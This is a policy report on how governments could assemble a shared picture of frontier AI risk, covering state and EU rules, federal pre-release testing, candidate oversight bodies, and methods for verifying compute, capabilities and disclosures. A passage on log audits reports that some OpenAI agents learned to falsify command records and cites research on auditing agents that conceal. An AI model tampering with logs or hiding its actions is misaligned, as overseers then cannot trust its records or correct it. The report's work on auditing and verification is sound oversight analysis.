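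New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state has opened registration, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The first audits are due in 2028. At the recent pace of progress, models' time horizons could grow more than tenfold before then.

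CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that state bills are converging on published safety frameworks, so developers can satisfy much of three states' law with similar documents. Federal officials using the shared picture would therefore gain little from collecting all three sets.

The EU's rules give officials more detail. Under the code of practice, a developer gives the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, a report with its risk assessment and test results. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers that could mean billions of euros, which would make withholding a report far more expensive than in California. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but developers that don't sign must still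 comply with the AI Act. Most of the material stays with the AI Office, so an American or British official would have to ask for it.

### Federal access before release

Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). A developer may offer early access to its model, ask for that decision while the model is still in development, and help choose the trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

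This early access is the most valuable existing source on new models' cyber abilities for the shared picture, but few people can see the results. The order sets no deadline for the government's answer, and developers have little chance to challenge a designation because the record is classified, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders can't tell how many models officials have examined or whether any developer declined to take part.

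President Trump and six AI companies also signed an accord on September 29. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists independent audits and protections against unintended access to other systems among the accord's commitments, and reports plans for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists internal controls and oversight by company boards. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the commitments, according to ABC News.

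Three bills before Congress would replace such arrangements with law. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a developer would have to hand over test results to sell it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would add the most to the shared picture because it would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see internal models before anyone planned a release. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

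### Who would run it?

The body that assembles the picture needs technical experts who can spot a misleading test result, clearance to read intelligence, and legal power to demand missing data. Its independence matters because officials may not like what the data show, and companies will share more freely with a body that isn't looking for a reason to punish them.

**The Director of National Intelligence with CAISI.** Rosen and Covino would make ODNI the central point for AI risk information. ODNI would gather classified threat intelligence, and CAISI would collect companies' risk reports and outside evaluations. ODNI would then send warnings to CISA, other agencies and industry at suitable classification levels. In a serious incident, a council of experts vetted in advance could assess the threat.

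ODNI has by far the best access to intelligence, but it has no power to make an American developer report. US rules on intelligence collection also treat American corporations much like American citizens, so agencies may accept what a company offers but face limits on gathering more. The current director, Jay Clayton, is also the president's AI czar, so he would be presenting evidence that might reflect badly on policy he is responsible for.

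Hersman wants an AI threat fusion center, where staff from several organisations would combine what they know, because arrangements made for cyberattacks won't suit biology. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and agencies already exchange unclassified warnings about them, but biological attacks are rare and the evidence about who might attempt one is highly secret.

The closest precedent is the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress put into law in 2004 after the 9/11 Commission's report. Its data comes mostly from government agencies with a duty to share, whereas an AI centre would depend on private companies. A new centre could have clear rules and some independence from the start, but Congress would probably have to fund it and give it powers, and it would have to compete for a small pool of experts.

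People in that pool are already changing jobs. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie review, one has since joined Anthropic, one has joined OpenAI, and one now works at the California office that receives SB 53 filings.

**CAISI as lead agency.** Egan and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security would put CAISI in charge. It has tested American and Chinese models, works with Britain's AISI and knows the developers' technical staff. Rosen and Covino say it doesn't have the authority or money for its present job. They want Congress to establish it in law and give it $84 million a year, the amount IFP also recommends. Its current budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

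ABC News reports that the centre's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, that the next one resigned after a few months, and that the head of its parent institute is now acting director. Two former officials said in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time the director was fired.

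Critics fear the White House could alter or bury findings that inconvenience the technology industry. Supporters think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right. In June the White House acted within a day on a phone call, when test results would have been a better basis for its decision. But the centre no longer publishes its reports, so outsiders can't compare what testers found with what officials announced. Closeness to the president would be much less worrying if the centre published its methods and regular results.

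**A weekly council of laboratories and agencies.** Jen Easterly, who ran CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) that technical leaders from the laboratories meet intelligence and security officials every week to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals was, and what to do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the evidence for and against each scenario and what was still unknown. The assessment would go to one White House official with authority to order more tests or call an emergency response.

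Easterly says the plan needs no new agency or law, and cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which competing companies shared threat information. The plan would also bring in the laboratories' expertise immediately. A 1972 law on advisory committees could complicate it, since the law normally requires a formal charter and open meetings when outsiders advise the government, although officials can close meetings on classified subjects. The bigger problem is that the companies would help judge evidence about themselves. Laboratories would also be reluctant to describe their near misses in front of competitors, so the council would probably work better if each company sent its detailed data to the government separately and council meetings covered only common patterns.

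**The Super Intelligence Force** is the only candidate with the political backing to start now. Trump announced it on October 4 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its co-chairs are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). The Force demanded immediate incident reports but named no penalty for failing to provide them.

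The force has no powers of its own, but its members' agencies do. The FTC can order companies to file reports on their business without suspecting them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their AI investments and partnerships. The FTC could probably use the same power to ask how developers divide their compute, which no other candidate could do without a new law. It generally has to keep trade secrets in such reports confidential, so sharing the answers would take careful arrangement. The force is also the least independent of the five. It reports to a president who wants America to lead in AI, and it has no obligation to tell Congress or the public what it learns.

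| Candidate | Technical expertise | Clearance | Legal power to demand data | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director of National Intelligence with CAISI | Mostly borrowed from CAISI | Strong | None over developers | Low while the director is also AI czar |
| AI threat fusion center | Would have to recruit it | Strong, if built as planned | None without a new law | Could be fairly high |
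| CAISI as lead agency | Strong but thinly staffed | Limited; the NSA decides on covered models | None | Weakened in autumn 2026 |
| Weekly council | Strong, from the laboratories | Members would need it | None | Low, because companies judge themselves |
| Super Intelligence Force | Borrowed | Strong | Considerable, through member agencies | Lowest |

CAISI would be the best agency to run the picture permanently if Congress gave it a legal basis, enough money and the power to require data. Most of the entries in the picture are technical, and a reader who can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one will misread the rest. ODNI could supply the classified part, and a weekly council could discuss the results with the companies. The White House would still decide whether to act on them.

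The National Transportation Safety Board is a good precedent for separating the people who assess evidence from those it might embarrass. The board, which investigates air crashes, began in 1967 inside the same department as the aviation regulator, whose failings it sometimes had to examine. Congress made it independent in 1975. An independent CAISI would be similarly free to report that the government had approved a dangerous model.

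Until Congress acts, the Super Intelligence Force is the body most likely to collect compulsory data. It could start with a single FTC order for quarterly compute figures and have CAISSI's staff analyse them. Sending the analysis to the relevant congressional committees would make it harder for officials to quietly drop an unwelcome result.

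## How could the data be checked?

If the FTC ordered developers to report their compute every quarter, officials would still have to check the figures, which is much easier for some indicators than for others. An inspector can count chips, but nobody outside a developer can directly observe how much of its research AI systems do. METR's review of Anthropic is the most detailed outside attempt to measure that, and it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Governments can already find and count hardware without the developer's help, but most methods of seeing what the hardware is doing need the developer's cooperation or are still being researched.

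### Ranking the indicators

The table ranks indicators by how far an outsider could check a report without trusting its author.

| Rank | Indicator | Independent evidence | Reason for its place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chip stocks | Sales, shipping and power records, satellite images, inspections | Chips are physical objects, and few companies make them |
| 2 | Total compute used | Power meters, cloud bills | Computing takes electricity, but power is a rough guide to the amount of work |
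| 3 | Capability scores | Repeated tests on the same checkpoint | Anyone with access can rerun a test, but the developer controls access |
| 4 | Size of a training run | Cloud records, power patterns | Outsiders must also know which jobs belong to the run |
| 5 | Division of compute among uses | Job logs, sampled projects | Someone has to judge what each job was for |
| 6 | Internal deployment | Agent logs, staff interviews | Only the developer holds the logs |
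| 7 | Incidents | Victims' records, agent logs | An auditor can confirm a reported incident but can't be sure that none is missing |
| 8 | Research automation | Internal test results, interviews | Analysts have no agreed unit, and companies keep most of the evidence secret |
| 9 | Intent | Whistleblowers, later conduct | Plans leave little physical trace and can change overnight |

This ranking assumes that developers let testers use their models. If a developer refused, capability scores would drop almost to the bottom, but chip inventories would stay at the top because other companies hold much of the evidence about them.

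The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount and location of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, which is why this report ranks the division of compute only fifth.

### Counting the chips

Several companies record the same chip for their own purposes. The maker records the sale, the shipper records the delivery, and the data-centre operator records the installation and the power bill. If a developer reported 400,000 chips but its suppliers had recorded delivering 500,000, officials would know to ask about the other 100,000.

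Financial filings give officials another set of figures to compare. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) call Anthropic's October prospectus the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. The prospectus describes about $800 billion in chip contracts, according to Downing. But by early November Anthropic had not filed its contracts for computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them. With the contracts and payment amounts, officials could compare Anthropic's figures with each supplier's books.

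Auditors also have to decide which chips count toward a developer's total. The big cloud companies sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, running them on the cloud companies' servers. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, while OpenAI did not before 2026, so Epoch AI treats the two developers differently. Two honest developers could report different totals for similar arrangements.

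Records are unreliable if someone falsifies them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip equaled one H100 in compute, they would make up about 2% of all AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. It rates on-site inspection among the most effective and the most intrusive. The company first sends in its export licence, a map of its racks and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list, photograph them and file a report. The sample can be small. If 1% of a company's 500,000 chips were missing, checking 300 random serial numbers would reveal at least one missing chip about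 95% of the time.

Inspectors also have to check that the chips are real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set up non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, in place of the ones they had shipped. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check in advance who will meet them and to test that the equipment runs.

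Remote checks cost less. An auditor can direct staff through a data centre over live video and ask them to open a particular rack or hold up a code, though AI-generated video makes such feeds easier to fake. Officials could also pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy. This would cause little disruption because data centres already replace chips that fail.

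Another check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server at a known place. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is probably no more than 1,000 km away. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that chip makers would spend under $1 million on the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year on the servers. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The method can't locate chips in transit or storage, and a skilled smuggler could distort the timing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using it as a first step and following up suspicious results with a video or on-site inspection.

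All these checks are seriously limited because they depend on declared lists of chips or sites. In the late 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors of AI chips would also have to search for undeclared sites, but Epoch AI's public tracking covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

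### Seeing what the chips are doing

Cloud companies hold the most useful records available today. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that a provider can probably tell from billing and basic technical data, without reading any code, whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job has used. The provider would need the customer's code and data to confirm which material the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that nobody has systematically tested whether the classifiers that sort such jobs still work when customers try to evade them. The records are also weaker evidence when a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, because it then keeps the records on itself.

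An outsider can measure a data centre's power use with a meter on its supply line, without trusting the operator. Training a large model makes power use rise and fall in a rhythm, as thousands of chips compute and then exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that rhythm in simulated power readings. When the operator did not disguise the training, they detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the best disguise they tried, they caught at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small-scale training, that disguise required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute.

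Measurements on real hardware are also promising. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's current for 23.4 hours with a coil around the supply cable. The method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if that rate held for each of 500,000 chips, an auditor would face about 57,000 false alarms an hour. A working system would therefore have to combine readings from many chips.

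Power readings alone are a poor measure of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that these readings leave room for a large amount of hidden computation. If the auditor can also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the amount that could go undetected falls, at best, to about 6% of declared capacity.

Researchers are designing systems around this kind of rerun. An auditor would record the data entering and leaving a cluster, repeat some of the declared jobs on separate machines and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers the recording step. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that combines network taps, reruns and physical monitoring, and would release only a report in a format both sides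 had agreed beforehand. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) judges that such tools aren't ready to deploy. If states agreed to pause training today, David thinks they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites.

Chips could eventually produce the evidence themselves. Advanced AI chips already contain a unique secret key that they can use to sign messages and confirm their identity, a process called attestation. Some recent chips also support confidential computing, which lets an evaluator run a private test on a developer's private model, using code both have reviewed, so that each learns only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that some states could probably defeat this protection.

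A chip that signed a reliable record of its own work would make the size of a training run much easier to check. Among experts consulted on the idea, the most optimistic expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives chip-based monitoring and location tracking on chips its lowest grade for readiness, meaning that they lack even a working prototype. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's work suggest that the grade for location tracking is out of date. Shipment tracking, data-centre inspections and outside evaluations get the paper's highest grade.

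### Repeating the tests

An outside tester can reproduce a capability score if the developer provides the same checkpoint, tools and token limit. The tester should also use private questions, because a much lower score on them would suggest that the model had seen the public ones in training.

Repeated tests are better at exposing understated abilities than at confirming that a model is harmless. If a developer reported that its model couldn't complete a simulated attack, an outside tester could disprove this by getting the model to complete it. But if the outside tester failed too, both might have missed the right tools or instructions.

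Some companies already volunteer their unreleased models for outside testing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR was assessing whether agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The exercise covered one month, and companies could decline to join without penalty. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

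### Auditing a compute allocation disclosure

Dean and Larsen propose that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute. Lifland says an auditor would need to confirm both that the company used its visible compute as it claims and that it has no compute the auditor can't see.

To check a company's labels, an auditor could draw entries at random from its job log, read the code and datasets, and trace which agents launched the work. The auditor would then label the jobs independently and compare the two sets of labels. Suppose 10% of the compute that a company labels as safety or other non-capabilities research was really used for capabilities research. If the auditor examined 30 projects from this category, drawn in proportion to their compute, the chance of picking at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If only 2% was mislabelled, the chance would be 45%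 in one fortnight but close to 100% over a year of fortnightly samples. The auditor would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled, and many cases are borderline.

An audit of logs can't be trusted if a person or an AI system has altered them. During the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents developed ways to make a record of computer commands show actions they hadn't taken, according to *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026). For this reason, METR urged developers in October to protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

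For the second job, the auditor would compare the log with purchase records, cloud invoices, power readings and inspections of data centres.

Dean and Larsen think that the basic version of their method couldn't verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have much more reason to cheat. Their main worries are hidden compute (work on chips outside the log) and misclassified work (capabilities research under another label). Either can happen without an outright lie, so they want companies to state explicitly that they do neither. They estimate that with stronger auditing measures, error could stay at about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat, though no developer has yet adopted this procedure.

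Six percent of OpenAI's compute fleet at the end of 2025 would have been about 105,000 H100-equivalents. At 30% utilisation, that would have been enough to take a training run past the American threshold in under six weeks.

### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents publicly reports that it used 150 million chip-hours over two weeks and that 7% of its capacity was idle. An auditor can compare these figures with the chip-hours available.

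| Item | Chip-hours | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available (500,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days) | 168.0 million | 100% |
| Reported as used | 150.0 million | 89.3% |
| Reported as idle | 11.8 million | 7.0% |
| Unexplained | 6.2 million | 3.7% |

The unexplained share looks small, but it could represent a great deal of training:

1. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, or 3.5 × 10^14 at 35% utilisation.
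2. One chip-hour at that rate is about 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP.
3. The 6.2 million unexplained chip-hours come to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.
4. If the same gap appeared in all 13 fortnights of a half-year, it would total about 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold.

A utilisation of 35% is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume. At 15%, the half-year total would be about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, still more than four times the EU's threshold.

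The gap may have an innocent explanation. If 37,000 of the chips arrived halfway through the fortnight, the company had 6.2 million fewer chip-hours than the auditor assumed, and delivery records would show it. Alternatively, the company and the auditor might have converted other chips to H100-equivalents at ratios that differed by about 4%.

The pattern over time would help tell error from concealment. Random record-keeping errors would sometimes make the gap negative. If they were typically about 3.7%, their average over 13 fortnights would usually be within about 1% of zero, so a steady gap of 3.7% would need another explanation.

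The idle figure also needs checking, since it is nearly twice as large as the gap. If all the supposedly idle chips had also been working, the half-year total would be about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Power readings would help, because an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one. The 6.2 million chip-hours equal about 18,600 chips running around the clock, which would draw about 24 megawatts at 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers.

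### Research automation and intent

METR's work at Anthropic shows that claims about research automation are much harder to check. The researchers held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staffing and employees' use of AI. Their central estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Even after confirming that test scores are genuine, an auditor would have to choose between analyses that give very different answers. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up is even less certain.

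An official who read only the public version of Anthropic's August risk report would have had less reason for concern than one who also saw the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

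Anthropic's redactions keep the public from repeating this analysis, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Governments could insist on the same right for any auditor whose full report they can't publish.

Nobody can audit what a company intends to do next month. Employees may know its plans and can tell officials, which is one reason the UN board counts whistleblower protection as a form of verification. Otherwise, officials have to judge a promise by conduct they can observe. If a company promised to slow its capabilities research, for example, they could check whether the share of compute going to that research had fallen.

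### What checking costs

Audit fees are modest for companies of this size. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Rerunning jobs would cost more. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, rerunning 1% of the work done by 500,000 H100-equivalents would cost close to $90 million a year.

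Developers have more reason to worry about exposure. An auditor who reads research code and datasets learns things that competitors would pay for, and becomes a target for thieves. METR had two notable security incidents earlier in 2026, and in one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. Auditors can also depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 11-week review, but it used free tokens from the company.

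Skilled staff may be the scarcest resource. If METR's review of Anthropic is a guide, repeating it every quarter at five developers would take about 550 weeks of work a year, or roughly a dozen full-time experts for a single indicator. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for the Commerce Department's export-control bureau in 2027 would fully close its resource gap, so they favour accredited private auditors.

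### Do imperfect checks still deter?

Companies may report honestly even when an auditor would probably miss a lie. In the standard economic account of enforcement, which Gans and Holden trace to work by Gary Becker in 1968, a violation is deterred when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Large penalties can therefore make up for rare inspections. Gans and Holden conclude that, for AI agents, rare random audits can work if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and nobody can learn in advance what the auditor will check. Both conditions would matter just as much for companies. Avellar and Grunewald argue similarly that a chip-control check that smugglers can evade is still useful if it makes evasion expensive. Dean and Larsen expect a disclosure rule to lead to internal checks at companies too, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't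 signing something false.

The main counterargument is that violators also learn from checks how to hide better. Gans and Holden find that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations harder to see. A clean audit could then reassure officials more than it should, as inspections of declared sites in Iraq once did.

The size of the penalty may decide which effect is stronger. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by hiding a training run. A $1 million fine, the maximum for a violation of SB 53, wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in turnover, and a 7% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. That difference supports Dean and Larsen's plan to move compute disclosures out of SB 53's safety frameworks as soon as possible.

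Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also promised minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31. The pledges are voluntary, set no date for the auditors to finish, and include no figures on compute.

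## What do classification and commercial secrecy keep out?

Classification stops governments from telling developers, and many allies, what they know about foreign AI programmes, attackers and weapons. Commercial secrecy stops developers from telling governments and one another about training methods, compute plans and unreleased models. Commercial secrecy keeps more out of a shared picture, because developers hold most of the relevant data. It is also easier to get around, because US law already lets a company give an agency most of its secrets in confidence. Developers' main doubt is whether the agency would keep those secrets safe and use them fairly.

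### What governments can't tell developers

US officials classify information when its release could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read it. Investigators look into each applicant's past, finances and foreign contacts, which often takes more than six months for Top Secret access. The applicant's employer needs a clearance too, and the government examines its foreign owners before granting one. American AI laboratories employ many foreign citizens, who usually can't get a clearance, so the researcher who would best understand a classified warning may not be allowed to read it.

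Agencies can release some of the information by writing a second version of a secret report that leaves out how they learned the facts. Intelligence officers call this a tearline, after the line on the page where a reader could tear off the shareable part. A tearline might warn a developer that a foreign service is trying to steal model parameters through contractors. The developer could then vet its contractors, but it wouldn't learn which one the agency suspected or how good the evidence was, because either detail could expose the source. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, points out that agencies can still share what they know about protecting secret facilities. That would help a developer guard its models but not work out what attackers want from them.

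Weapons data is harder to share. US law treats nuclear weapons design information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, so a developer can't simply write an answer key and test its model against it. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models instead, and CSET wants national laboratories to continue similar work with classified chemical and biological data. Under the June 2026 order, agencies are to share results from the classified cyber benchmarks with developers "as appropriate". A developer that learns only that its model crossed the threshold won't know what to fix. A cleared employee could see the details, but if the developer used them to build a filter that blocked exactly the sensitive questions, outsiders could identify those questions from what it blocked.

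The gap may be widest in biology. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The benchmark measured knowledge, not the ability to make a biological weapon. Developers also can't see the classified evidence about who might be trying to make one.

### What developers won't tell governments

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods, datasets and compute plans can all qualify. The protection ends once the information becomes public, so company lawyers resist any disclosure they can't control. But trade-secret law doesn't stop a company from sharing its secrets with a regulator in confidence. In the United States, a federal employee who leaks a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year. The Supreme Court also held in 1984 that the government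 may owe a company compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to protect.

Developers also worry about public-records requests. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask for federal records, but agencies may withhold confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, agencies no longer have to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. An agency would therefore have good grounds to refuse a rival's request for a developer's compute figures.

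Securities law pushes listed companies to disclose information, but only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A near miss that alarmed a biosecurity official might not matter to investors. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general grants a delay for national security. They also can't give selected investors important news before everyone else, though they may report it confidentially to an agency. Officials who read such reports would know things that could move share prices, so they would need strict limits on trading.

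Developers withhold some information for reasons that have little to do with competitors. Belfield notes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (January 2025) that a full account of a company's security could show attackers its weak points. A description of training data might also provide evidence for copyright lawsuits. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues add in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that a duty to disclose test results could lead some developers to test less rigorously.

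Developers also fear that the government will use the data against them. Hersman writes that the June controls seemed punitive and arbitrary, and that the government and the companies have little trust in each other. Anthropic had tested its safeguards alongside the government and still lost both models, and the Pentagon, which buys AI models, had labelled it a supply-chain risk. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that sharing early results is risky and offers no protection. People in the field change jobs often, so an official who has read five developers' training plans might later work for one of them.

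### Why competitors keep quiet with one another

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal without considering their benefits. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that an agreement to delay models could fall into this group because it looks like a limit on output. Companies might even hesitate to agree on giving the government more than 30 days with their unreleased models, though a company that did so alone could lose ground to the others.

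People who helped shape a bill on the subject wrote the article, so they have a stake in its argument, but the testimony they cite is specific. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, which is copying a model by training on its outputs, and had not discussed how to counter it. He estimated that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Each company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so no one can tell whether the same group is copying several models at once.

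Antitrust law may well allow more cooperation than AI companies attempt. According to Lawfare, the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter cautious companies. In late 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and getting a formal opinion from them often takes months. New guidelines wouldn't stop private lawsuits. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused four AI companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

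Congress solved a similar problem for cybersecurity. The agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't block the sharing of cyber threat information, and Congress wrote that protection into law 20 months later. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July, would extend similar protection to companies that exchange information about six kinds of AI security risk, including model theft, help with weapons and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they notified the Justice Department first. A company that relied on the protection in court would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk.

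The bill has not become law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to pass an exemption through defense legislation. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration has called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out smaller rivals.

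Two details of the bill would limit its use for a shared picture. It would not permit companies to exchange price or cost information, and a developer's compute budget is largely a cost. It would also let the Justice Department use notices of an agreed delay only to decide whether to seek a court order against the companies. If three developers agreed to hold back a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, the antitrust division would know, but it couldn't give the notice to CAISI, and the public could never obtain it under FOIA.

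Belfield argues that competition law shouldn't be a concern if a company publishes sensitive information or gives it to a government instead of sharing it privately with selected competitors. An agency could therefore collect figures from each developer separately, as long as it didn't pass one developer's figures to another.

### The government's secret testing framework

The administration has also kept its own rules secret. The June order didn't require officials to publish the voluntary framework for pre-release access or to keep it secret. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling", according to Fortune (2026).

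Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) said revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 it refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

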